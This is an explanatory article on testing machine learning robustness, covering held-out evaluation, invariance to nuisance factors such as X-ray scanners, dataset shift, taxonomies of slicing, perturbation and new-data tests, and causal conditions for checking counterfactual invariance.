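# Slicing, perturbation and new-data tests of machine learning robustness

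## What invariance means and why a held-out test cannot show it

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. A chest X-ray classifier learns from thousands of images, each labelled with the correct answer ("pneumonia" or "no pneumonia"), and then outputs a label for new images. Robustness testing studies how a model behaves when conditions vary, and researchers do it in three main ways. A slicing test compares the model's performance across groups within an existing test set, such as men and women. A perturbation test alters existing test inputs and measures how the predictions or the accuracy change. A new-data test evaluates the model on unaltered examples from a different distribution, such as X-rays from another hospital.

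Researchers run these tests on top of a more basic one, and the reason for them lies in what the basic one leaves out.

### The held-out test and its guarantee

Developers usually split their data at random, train the model on one part and score it on the rest. This is a held-out test, which uses examples that were not used in training but come from the same distribution as the training data. A distribution is the source of the examples, including how often each kind of input appears with each label. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that benchmarks, the public contests in which researchers rank their models, rely on this split.

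The logic of the method is statistical estimation. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the test score of a model $f$ as its empirical error,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $D_e$ is the evaluation set, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a measure of how wrong a prediction is. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is simply the share of wrong answers. What the developer wants to know is the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, the average over an endless supply of new examples from the same distribution. The score is a sound estimate of it under three conditions: the model is independent of the evaluation data, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. With 1,000 images and an accuracy of 80%, the margin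 of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way.

A held-out test gives a strong but narrow guarantee. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the guarantee no longer holds, however large the test set was. Because it concerns aggregate performance, it also doesn't cover any particular patient or group. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) objects that a held-out score weights all examples and all errors equally. A system with 99% accuracy may therefore have severe faults in the remaining 1%.

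### Nuisance factors and invariance

Mount Sinai Hospital in New York illustrates the gap. It used portable X-ray scanners from one manufacturer in its wards and from another in its emergency department, according to *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The archived emergency images had inverted colours and distinctive text. Pneumonia was also more common among the ward patients, at 41.1% against 32.8%. Even without such obvious marks, images from different manufacturers differ in texture because their scanners use different reconstruction algorithms, according to *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026).

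The scanner is a nuisance factor here, a property of the input that should not affect the prediction. But it carries information about the answer, and a model can learn to use that information.

Suppose a held-out set contains 1,000 X-rays, 500 from the ward's scanner and 500 from the emergency department's. Of the ward patients, 400 have pneumonia, compared with 100 of the emergency patients, a difference exaggerated to keep the arithmetic easy. One classifier, the "lung model", depends only on the lungs and is right about 80% of the patients with pneumonia and 80% of those without, on either scanner. Another, the "scanner model", outputs "pneumonia" for every ward image and "no pneumonia" for every emergency image. It is right about 400 of the 500 patients in each department, so its accuracy is also 80%.

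What separates them is invariance, the property that a model's prediction stays the same when a nuisance factor changes and all else is equal. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give it a formal definition. Let $Z$ be the nuisance factor and $X(z)$ the input that would have arisen had $Z$ taken the value $z$, with everything else fixed. A model $f$ is invariant to $Z$ if

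$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, except perhaps in cases of probability zero. In the example, $X(z)$ and $X(z')$ are two X-rays of the same patient at the same moment, one from each scanner. The lung model satisfies the equation. The scanner model violates it for every patient.

The formula for the held-out score uses only the model's outputs for images that exist, and each patient was scanned on only one scanner. The formula for invariance also uses the model's output for the image the other scanner would have produced of the same patient. That image is never in the held-out set, so collecting more held-out data can't show whether the model is invariant.

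Someone who knows which scanner produced each image can still test for invariance indirectly. Veitch and colleagues prove that if the disease causes the appearance of the image, as pneumonia does, an invariant model's predictions must be statistically independent of the scanner among patients with the same diagnosis. The scanner model fails this check. But a model can pass without being invariant, because the check compares groups, whereas invariance concerns individual patients. For example, a model might assign a high risk to healthy patients with large hearts and a low risk to those with small hearts on the ward scanner, and do the reverse on the emergency scanner. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, healthy patients' predictions have the same distribution on both scanners, even though each patient's prediction depends on the scanner. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*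 (2023) similarly concludes that such independence conditions give little assurance about how invariant a model is, even in the simplest cases.

### The model that always gives one answer

A model can satisfy the definition of invariance without being useful. A classifier that outputs "no pneumonia" for every image is perfectly invariant to the scanner and to every other nuisance factor, but it is useless because its output does not depend on the lungs either.

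So invariance is only meaningful in a model that is also accurate. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) makes a similar point about robustness in general. If a change has no causal influence on the thing that is supposed to stay stable, that thing is trivially robust to the change. And if a model does badly on ordinary held-out data, they write, "robustness is the least of its problems". Veitch and colleagues combine invariance and accuracy by looking for the invariant predictor with the lowest average loss.

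Accuracy can also mislead when one label is rare. In the US National Institutes of Health data that Zech and colleagues used, 1.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label. A constant model that always predicts "no pneumonia" would be 98.8% accurate on this data but miss every case. A fair assessment compares a model's accuracy with that of always predicting the most common label, or measures accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients.

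### Spurious correlation and dataset shift

The link between scanner and pneumonia in the example is a spurious correlation, an association between a nuisance factor and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A held-out test set from the same source contains the same association, so a model that relies on it does well on the test. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that the problem stays hidden until the model is used on data without the association.

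Definitions of "spurious correlation" vary, and the differences matter for testing. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the moon. This definition is hard for machine learning researchers to apply because they can seldom intervene on the world to test what causes what. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead define a spurious correlation as a relationship that is prone to change between training and test distributions. Under this definition, a single distribution cannot reveal a spurious correlation, because the relationship is fixed within it.

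Defining objectionable dependences by their instability can miss some of them. Doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so a model that treats a portable scan as a sign of pneumonia might do well at many hospitals. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model could generalise and still have little clinical use. Whether a dependence is objectionable is partly a judgement about what the model is for, so data alone cannot settle it.

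Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution that supplied the training data and the one on which people test or use the model. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), following a 2012 review by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, defines several kinds formally. Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, while the relation of input to label stays the same. For two distributions $A$ and $B$,

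$$P_A(X) \neq P_B(X), \qquad P_A(Y \mid X) = P_B(Y \mid X).$$

If the emergency department in the example doubles its intake and nothing else changes, the result is covariate shift. Both models stay 80% accurate, because each was 80% accurate on each scanner separately.

Concept shift is a change in the relation of input to label, $P(Y \mid X)$. The obvious cause is a difference in how people label. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a more liberal rule than at the other two institutions in that study. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this "annotation shift". But concept shift can also occur when the labelling rule stays the same. Suppose a second hospital owns the same two scanners, half its patients have pneumonia, and staff choose the scanner by tossing a coin. Judging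 from the ward scanner's texture alone, the chance of pneumonia was 80% at the first hospital but is 50% at the second. The scanner is visible in the image, so the relation of image to label has changed.

Puli and colleagues isolate exactly this change. They consider a family of distributions of the form

$$p_D(y, z, x) = p(y)\; p_D(z \mid y)\; p(x \mid z, y).$$

In the X-ray case, the three factors are the overall rate of disease, the scanner that patients with a given diagnosis go to, and the resulting image. Only the second factor differs from one hospital $D$ to another. At the coin-toss hospital, the lung model stays at 80% and the scanner model drops to 50%. If a hospital swapped the two machines between departments, the scanner model would fall to 20%, well below chance. Puli and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple mathematical example, in which the best possible predictor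 under one member of such a family can do worse under another member than a predictor that ignores the input.

Invariance to two known scanners does not guarantee invariance to a third whose make is absent from the training data. Castro and colleagues call it "acquisition shift" when the same anatomy yields a different image.

### Three questions in the word "robust"

Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation in which a target stays stable, within a tolerance, under specified changes to something else. The claim that a model "is robust" doesn't specify the target, the tolerance or the changes, so people interpret it differently. Some want to know whether the model does equally well on every group, and others whether its answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. A hospital considering buying the model will mostly care whether its accuracy holds up in a new place.

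The example shows how far apart the answers can be.

| Model | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on ward / emergency images | Answers that change with the scanner | Accuracy at the coin-toss hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung model | 80% | 80% / 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Scanner model | 80% | 80% / 80% | 100% | 50% |
| Always "no pneumonia" | 50% | 20% / 80% | 0% | 50% |

The scanner model is equally accurate on both scanners' images, although its predictions depend only on the scanner. Splitting the images by both scanner and diagnosis would expose this, since the model is wrong about all 100 healthy ward patients. The constant model is perfectly invariant, but its accuracy differs greatly between the two departments. A model's accuracy at a new hospital depends on the hospital. The scanner model would keep its 80% accuracy at one that allocates its machines as the first did.

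*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* notes that current methods mostly measure robustness with task performance metrics such as accuracy. These metrics suit the hospital's question better than the one about stable answers, because accuracy can stay level while many individual answers change, if as many change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

### Why two models can tie

Nothing in the usual training procedure ensures that it reliably produces the lung model. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with similar held-out performance, and they compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. If the procedure responds only to held-out performance, its choice among these models is arbitrary and may depend on something as incidental as the random seed, the number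 that fixes the random starting values of training. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) links this to the "Rashomon effect", the existence of many different models that perform about equally well.

In the extreme case, every ward patient has pneumonia, no emergency patient does, and the lungs always show whether a patient has it. A flawless lung model and the scanner model then give the same answer on every image from this hospital, so both score 100% on a test set of any size drawn from it.

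D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the best held-out score requires the shortcut. In the earlier example, the lung model is 80% accurate. If 90% of ward patients and 10% of emergency patients have pneumonia, the scanner model scores 90% and ranks first on the held-out test. One would expect every well-trained model to share the same defect under a structural conflict, whereas under underspecification the developer can get a good model without losing held-out accuracy, but may not have done so. To find out, the developer needs images on which the two models disagree, such as one of a healthy patient taken on the ward scanner. In the extreme case, the hospital's own data contain no such images.

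## How researchers classify robustness tests

Researchers have classified the tests that go beyond a score on held-out data under several overlapping schemes. The same test has different names in different schemes and sometimes falls into different categories.

### Stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluations

D'Amour and colleagues use the term "stress test" for an evaluation that probes a model with specially designed inputs, and they define three types.

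A stratified evaluation is a slicing test. The tester picks a feature $A$, such as the patient's sex, and divides a standard test set $D'$ into groups

$$D'_a = \{(x_i, y_i) : A_i = a\},$$

one for each value $a$.

A shifted evaluation measures average performance on a test set drawn from a distribution $P'$ that differs from the training distribution $P$. Researchers can obtain $P'$ by applying a transformation $T$ to ordinary inputs, which gives test examples $(T(x), y)$. ImageNet-C, for example, adds noise and other corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Researchers can also collect new data with a different method or instrument. Shifted evaluations therefore include new-data tests and many perturbation tests.

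A contrastive evaluation works at the level of single examples. Its data are matched sets

$$z_i = \big(T_j(x_i)\big)_{T_j \in \mathcal{T}},$$

each containing versions of one base input $x_i$ under a collection of transformations $\mathcal{T}$. The metric compares the model's outputs within each set. If all the transformations are label-preserving, meaning that they leave the correct answer unchanged, any disagreement within a set is a fault. The simplest matched set is a matched pair, an original and one altered version, and the share of pairs in which the model's answer changes is the flip rate. D'Amour and colleagues include this type because an average over a shifted test set can hide finer patterns.

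### Robustness Gym and its case study

Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Gym*, sort tests by how the tester makes the examples. Their toolkit is for natural language processing (NLP), and it supports four "idioms", which they illustrate with film reviews from the website IMDB:

- A subpopulation is a part of the dataset where the model may do badly, such as reviews of fewer than 50 words.
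- A transformation alters the data to check that the model responds correctly, for instance by replacing words with synonyms.
- An attack alters the data to exploit a weakness. Adding "aaaabbbb" to the end of reviews might make the model misclassify them.
- An evaluation set is an existing dataset or a set of newly written examples, such as film reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist.

Goel and colleagues call the product of any of these a "slice", a wider use of the word than usual.

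Sorting tests this way is useful in practice because most tools supported only some types of test, and the types differ in how much computation they need. A subpopulation test can reuse predictions the model has already made, whereas an attack can need a great deal of computation.

Goel and colleagues tried the toolkit in a three-hour session with a member of the team behind Salesforce's commercial sentiment classifier, which judges the attitude that a text expresses. They could send texts to the model and see its predictions, but not its inner workings. The team's main concern was bias, so they began with subpopulations containing words about identity. On nine such words, performance was no lower than the model's average. They then grouped the texts by topic, and on some topics performance fell by up to 18%. Performance also fell by 6% under four transformations that imitated typing errors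 and paraphrases, and by 5% on a public sentiment dataset from outside the company. Altogether they examined 172 subpopulations and found significant drops on 12.

So the largest drops were in areas the team had not been examining. The count of 12 is harder to interpret, since a search through 172 groups will turn up some low scores by chance. Although the transformations altered existing texts, the reported 6% is a fall in overall performance and doesn't measure how many individual answers changed.

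Other papers reduce the four idioms to three. *Perturbations and Subpopulations for Testing Robustness in Token-Based Argument Unit Recognition* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2022) treats attacks as a form of perturbation. *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets* (Mille, Dhole and colleagues, 2021) uses subpopulations, transformations and "data shift". It compares transformed examples only with their originals, so it can treat the alteration as an intervention and measure its causal effect. *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) keeps this division and offers 117 transformations and 23 filters for picking out subpopulations.

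Mille and colleagues use "data shift" for every test set that does not derive from the original one. This includes a set of 500 randomly chosen training examples, on which an overfitted model should do unusually well. This usage is broader than dataset shift in the ordinary sense, which would not cover a random sample of the training data.

### The source of the shift and the kind of evidence

In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) developed GenBench, a taxonomy with five axes. The most relevant axis here, "shift source", describes where the difference between the training and test data comes from. They distinguish four sources by how much the experimenter controls.

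In a naturally occurring shift, the experimenter controls neither the data nor the split, as when a model is trained on text from one period and tested on text from another. With artificially partitioned natural data, the text is natural but the experimenter chooses the split, for example by reserving the longest sentences for testing. In a generated shift, either the training data or the test data is natural and the experimenter designs the other. With fully generated data, the experimenter designs both.

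Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments from 449 papers by the source of the data shift. Almost half used naturally occurring shifts, 11% used fully generated data, and the rest used one of two other sources. The papers came from one NLP archive and had some form of "generalisation" or "generalise" in the title or abstract, so the shares don't necessarily hold for robustness testing as a whole. More than a fifth of the studies with a practical motivation used artificially partitioned or fully generated data. It is uncertain whether the results of those studies carry over to natural text, because Hupkes and colleagues know of very few studies that directly compare sources.

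Regulators use yet another division. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but leaves the technical detail to standards. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, describe the only international robustness standard that the EU had adopted by then, a technical report on neural networks called ISO/IEC TR 24029-1. It divides assessment methods into three groups:

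- Statistical methods measure how far performance drops relative to an unperturbed reference set.
- Formal methods give mathematical proofs, but under restrictive assumptions.
- Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement.

This scheme classifies evidence but doesn't specify what a tester should change. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers. One tested a kidney cancer model against six kinds of adversarial attack. The other took a tuberculosis model trained on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both studies compared the same performance metric before and after, so both seem to fit the "statistical" heading, although they examined very different threats. A planned third part of the standard should cover adversarial robustness and distribution shift, but Tamponi and colleagues doubt that it will be specific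 enough.

### Where the examples come from and how to score them

The table classifies seven tests under four of the schemes. Researchers made some of these classifications themselves, and the others follow from their definitions. The table has no column for the ISO report, which would classify almost all of the tests as "statistical".

| Test | D'Amour and colleagues | Goel and colleagues | Mille and colleagues | Hupkes and colleagues (shift source) |
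|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by group on the usual test set | Stratified | Subpopulation | Subpopulation | None, as there is no shift |
| Corrupted images, average accuracy | Shifted | Transformation | Transformation | Generated |
| Corrupted images, each compared with its original | Contrastive | Transformation | Transformation | Generated |
| Alterations chosen by an adversary | Shifted or contrastive | Attack | Transformation | Generated |
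| Newly written sentences | Shifted, or contrastive if in matched sets | Evaluation set | Data shift | Generated |
| Old data divided anew between training and testing | Shifted | No clear place | No clear place | Artificially partitioned |
| X-rays from another hospital | Shifted | Evaluation set | Data shift | Naturally occurring |

The two rows on corrupted images show the main difficulty, which is that D'Amour and colleagues' category depends on how the result is calculated, even when the images are identical. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and 780 after someone blurs them. Average accuracy has fallen by two percentage points. But if 70 answers went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, at least 120 answers changed, a flip rate of at least 12%.

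Written out for $n$ images, the two scores are

$$A_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(T(x_i)) = y_i\big], \qquad F_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(T(x_i)) \neq f(x_i)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The accuracy $A_T$ requires the correct labels but not the original images. The flip rate $F_T$ requires the originals but not the labels. Accuracy can't change by more than the flip rate, because an answer has to change before it can become right or wrong.

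These schemes mix two criteria, where the test examples come from and how the tester scores them. Goel and colleagues, Mille and colleagues, and the shift-source axis all classify mainly by origin. D'Amour and colleagues use origin to some extent, but they separate shifted from contrastive tests by scoring. CheckList, a tool that builds test sentences from templates, therefore appears in different categories. Goel and colleagues list it under evaluation sets because people write the examples, while D'Amour and colleagues cite it as an example of contrastive evaluation.

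Recent perturbation studies still use "robustness" for different quantities. *TestifAI* (2026) treats perturbations as a shift in the distribution of inputs and scores a model by the share of inputs it still classifies correctly. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (2025) instead measures how often an evaluation result changes when the input changes.

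### Making a shift out of old data

Some tests create a shift without altering an example or collecting a new one. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) grouped ImageNet classes into broader "superclasses", such as "dog", and randomly assigned the original classes within each superclass to either training or testing. A model might therefore learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians.

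ImageNet's hierarchy groups classes by word meaning, so it places "umbrella" and "roof" together as coverings although they look nothing alike. Santurkar and colleagues reworked the hierarchy by visual similarity and built four benchmarks with 13 to 30 superclasses each. In most cases, standard models' accuracy fell by more than 30% when they were tested on unfamiliar subclasses. Human annotators lost only a little accuracy, which suggests the task was still fair. But they chose between two superclasses at a time, so the size of their drop isn't directly comparable with the models'.

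BREEDS is artificially partitioned natural data when classified by origin, and a shifted evaluation when classified by scoring. It doesn't clearly fit any of Robustness Gym's idioms because it requires training a new model. A finished classifier that was already trained on Dalmatians can't be tested on them as an unseen breed. BREEDS therefore tests training methods and model designs, and doesn't directly assess a product that someone is about to buy.

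Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, generalise the idea. They describe each example by attributes $y^1, \dots, y^K$, one of which is the label, and write the distribution as

$$p(y^{1:K}, x) = p(y^{1:K})\; p(x \mid y^{1:K}).$$

Only the first factor, the frequency of each combination of attributes, changes between training and testing. The way a combination produces an image stays the same.

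"A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift" defines three shifts and illustrates them with coloured shapes. If the task is to recognise the shape, colour is a nuisance factor. Under "spurious correlation", the training images might be mostly blue ellipses and red hearts. Under "low-data drift", only a few of the training shapes are red, and under "unseen data shift", none are. The test set contains every combination of shape and colour equally often.

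Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets, and no method was always best. The choice of attribute also mattered. On the coloured shapes, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when the task was to name the colour, but not to unseen colours when the task was to name the shape. A general claim of robustness to "unseen data shift" would hide this difference.

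Their framework also shows how close a slicing test can come to a shift test. If only the frequencies of the combinations change, a finished model's accuracy on the new distribution is a weighted average of its accuracies on the old slices:

$$A' = \sum_a p'(a)\, A_a,$$

where $a$ is a combination of attributes, $p'(a)$ its new frequency and $A_a$ the model's accuracy on it. The scanner model from the X-ray example is always right about two of the four combinations of scanner and diagnosis, and always wrong about the other two. At the coin-toss hospital, each combination makes up a quarter of the images, so the formula gives 50%. Nobody has to visit that hospital to work this out.

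The calculation fails if a combination is missing from the old test set, as it would be with a third make of scanner, or if the same combination looks different in the new place. Otherwise, the choice between calling the test slicing and calling it shift is partly a matter of presentation. *ConceptScope* (2025) divides an existing test set into four groups by visual concept and interprets the groups as a spectrum of distribution shift, without using an outside dataset.

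### Attacks and hand-written tests

Adversarial attacks have the same form as other perturbations, but someone chose the alteration because it makes the model fail, often after an automated search. For example, adding a fixed string to every review would be an ordinary transformation if the tester had picked the string in advance for some other reason.

This changes the meaning of the score. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of permitted alterations, an ideal attack measures

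$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \mathbf{1}\big[f(T(x_i)) = y_i\big],$$

the share of inputs that the model gets right under every permitted alteration. A real search may miss the worst one, in which case the model looks more robust than it is. The formal methods in the ISO report aim to close this gap with a proof. The altered inputs may also differ from one model to the next, because the search responds to each model's weaknesses. Mille and colleagues cite a further objection, that adversarial methods tend to confuse examples from outside the distribution with examples that are merely rare in the dataset. They think it better to oversample the rare ones.

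Hand-written tests raise a different problem. HANS is a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its examples break shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence follows if it shares many words with the other. Goel and colleagues list HANS as an evaluation set, and Hupkes and colleagues list it as a generated shift. Both labels are reasonable, but the distribution $P'$ exists only in the rules written for the test. A model that scores 60% on such a set fails in a way that its developers should know about, but the score doesn't estimate how often the model will fail in use.

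Some datasets are both hand-written and adversarial. Goel and colleagues list one of these, ANLI, as an attack in one place and as an evaluation set in another.

### Newer schemes

Surveys of large language models now tend to divide robustness by threat. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) separates "adversarial robustness", which concerns deliberately manipulated prompts, from "OOD robustness" (OOD stands for "out of distribution"), which concerns unexpected real-world situations. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar division but acknowledges that the categories often overlap. Typing errors, for example, were ordinary noise in the Salesforce study, but this survey notes that researchers have also used them as adversarial tools. The altered sentence could be the same in both cases, so dividing tests by intent doesn't determine how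 to build or score them.

*TESTNAV* (2026) sorts testing methods for deep learning by what they vary. Input-level methods generate or rank individual inputs, perturbation-level benchmarks usually apply one family of alterations at a time, and configuration-level methods combine several families. These categories subdivide perturbation tests and do not include a separate one for slicing or for newly collected data.

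The scheme in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to separating origin from scoring. It covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by acting in an environment, and has one system for describing what changed in the environment and another for measuring the response. Testers who know what changed can use both, but should claim robustness only to the conditions they tested. If they know only that performance fell, they can still measure the fall but can't claim robustness to a particular cause. The same rule would suit the X-ray classifier, because a drop in accuracy at a new hospital could come from the scanner, the patients or the labelling, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't identify which.

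### Rare and severe failures

Rostamzadeh and colleagues criticize tests on shifted data for the same reason they criticize held-out scores. They argue that both estimate how likely the model is to make an error relative to some reference dataset, so a rare failure barely affects the result. They give the example of a self-driving car, for which misclassifying a pedestrian matters far more than misclassifying a can on the street.

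If a dangerous situation occurs once in 10,000 inputs, a random test set of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing even one example. A flip rate, the share of input pairs on which the model's answer changes, can also hide dangerous failures because it is an average. One changed answer in 1,000 pairs gives a rate of 0.1% whether the object was a can or a person.

In software engineering, unit tests check a small piece of code against cases with known correct behaviour. Some researchers recommend a similar approach for machine learning models, which would mean designing tests for particular corner cases and ranking them by the severity of failure. Looking beyond random samples is an old idea. A 1986 paper by Guida and Mauri proposed testing language systems on many phrasings of the same sentence as well as on a random sample.

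The objection applies less to some tests than to others. Rostamzadeh and colleagues themselves regard fairness and robustness metrics as ways of giving extra attention to parts of the tail, and they count adversarial examples and CheckList-style tests as unit tests. A slice of images containing pedestrians would serve the same purpose if someone thought to create it and the test set had enough such images. A list of corner cases also can't replace a test on a realistic distribution, because passing or failing a case doesn't show how often it will arise.

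## What each kind of test can show in principle

Invariance, $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$, means that a model gives the same answer to two versions of the same input. A perturbation test is meant to compute both sides of this equation. Slicing tests and new-data tests use only one image per patient, so they provide evidence about invariance only under assumptions about how the data arose. Veitch and colleagues worked out those assumptions for two common situations. Researchers have since extended their results and debated how much evidence a passed test provides.

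### Two causal structures

Sometimes the input causes the label. Suppose a shopping site wants to predict how many readers will vote a product review "helpful". Readers vote after reading the review, so its text $X$ causes the votes $Y$. The nuisance factor $Z$ is the review's sentiment. The developers find that the prediction changes when they replace "Great shoes!" with "Bad shoes!".

In other tasks the label causes the input. Veitch and colleagues call this the anti-causal direction, because the model predicts a cause from its effect. For example, a model predicts a film review's star rating $Y$ from its text $X$, but the reviewer's opinion of the film comes first and shapes the text. Here $Z$ is the film's genre, and the prediction changes when someone replaces "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a star of romances. X-ray classification is also anti-causal.

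In both cases they split the input into three parts by causal role, without having to say which words or pixels belong to which:

- $X_Z^\perp$ is the part that the nuisance factor does not affect, such as the state of the lungs.
- $X_Y^\perp$ is the part with no causal link to the label, such as a scanner's texture.
- $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ is the part with a link to both. An enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer and more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful.

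An invariant model's output depends only on $X_Z^\perp$. Ordinary training often produces a model that also depends on $X_Y^\perp$, because $X_Y^\perp$ carries information about $Z$, which helps to predict $Y$.

The association between $Z$ and $Y$ can come from confounding, meaning a common cause. For example, books may attract positive reviews, and people who buy books may also click "helpful" more readily. The association can also come from selection. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Genre then predicts the rating in this dataset, even if it doesn't among films in general. Veitch and colleagues call an association "purely spurious" if, once $Z$ is known, the part $X_Z^\perp$ contains all the input's information about the label.

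### What invariance implies for ordinary data

Their main theorem lists conditions that an invariant model's predictions must satisfy in data that anyone can collect. The sign $\perp$ between two quantities means that they are statistically independent, and a vertical bar means "given".

- If the label causes the input, then $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.
- If the input causes the label and the association comes only from confounding, then $f(X) \perp Z$.
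- If the input causes the label, the association comes only from selection and it is purely spurious, then $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.

This holds because an invariant model uses only $X_Z^\perp$, so any independence between $X_Z^\perp$ and $Z$ carries over to its output. In the X-ray case, the lungs are related to the scanner only through the disease, because sicker patients go to the ward, so the link disappears among patients with the same diagnosis. In the helpfulness case with confounding, a review's topic and its sentiment are already unrelated, so nothing needs to be held fixed. Holding the votes fixed would create a link between them. Among reviews with many votes, one on a dull topic probably got them for another reason, such as an audience of book buyers, and book reviews tend to be positive.

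A tester who knows $Z$ and $Y$ for every example can check these conditions by slicing, but the result depends on which condition they check. The lung model from the earlier example correctly classifies 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones on either scanner. Of the 500 ward patients, 400 are sick, so the model outputs "pneumonia" for $320 + 20 = 340$ of them, or 68%. Of the 500 emergency patients, 100 are sick, so it outputs "pneumonia" for $80 + 80 = 160$, or 32%. The model therefore violates $f(X) \perp Z$, although it is invariant. It satisfies the correct condition, because its rate of positive predictions is 80% among the sick and 20% among the healthy on both scanners.

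Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, tried this on census data about income. In fairness research, "counterfactual fairness" is defined by the same equation as invariance, with $Z$ a protected attribute such as race. They simulated three kinds of bias in the data and built a counterfactually fair predictor for each. Each predictor came within 0.005 of meeting the condition that matched its bias, but missed the other two by about 0.08 to 0.82.

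Training a model to satisfy the wrong condition can make it less robust. Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on the anti-causal task of predicting from the text of Amazon reviews whether the product was tagged as clothing, with sentiment as the nuisance factor. They added a penalty to the training objective for violating one condition or the other, then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. The penalty for violating $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ made predictions less sensitive to the swaps, while the penalty for violating $f(X) \perp Z$ made them more sensitive. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) gives a similar warning for models trained on data from several environments, such as several hospitals.

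So the tester has to know the causal structure, and Veitch and colleagues consider such domain knowledge essential. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to infer the structure from data instead. They reason that a model made to satisfy the condition for the wrong structure has to discard useful information, so it predicts less well than a model that satisfies the right one. Their method recovered the true structure on synthetic benchmarks, but it still needs two weaker assumptions, that one of three candidate structures is correct and that the training environments differ enough to tell them apart.

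### Why a passed check does not establish invariance

Suppose a model detects 80% of pneumonia cases on either the ward scanner or the emergency scanner. If 100 patients with pneumonia were each scanned on both, the model would miss 20 on each scanner. These could be the same 20 patients, in which case no answer depends on the scanner, or two entirely different groups of 20, in which case 40 of the 100 answers depend on it. In practice, each patient has only one image, so the hospital's records look the same either way.

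*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* makes this precise. For a yes-or-no output and two values of $Z$, every individual belongs to one of four types: always "yes", always "no", "yes" only under the first value, or "yes" only under the second. Ordinary data determine the share of "yes" answers under each value, which leaves one number free in the shares of the four types. If the share of "yes" answers is $p$ under both values, the flip rate can be anything from 0 to the smaller of $2p$ and $2(1-p)$. For $p = 0.5$ the range is 0 to 100%. A model that detects 80% of pneumonia cases on either scanner may miss the same 20% of these patients on both scanners or a completely different 20% on each, so its flip rate among patients with pneumonia lies between 0 and 40%. The paper proves that no set of independence conditions puts any general limit on the flip rate.

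When the check fails, the same arithmetic gives a lower limit on how often the model violates invariance. Suppose a model detects pneumonia in 90% of sick ward patients but only 60% of sick emergency patients, and the two groups are alike except for the scanner. Then the model's answers depend on the scanner for at least 30% of these patients, and the true figure could be as high as 50%. Under a causal assumption, slicing can therefore refute invariance and bound the size of the violation, but it can't confirm invariance.

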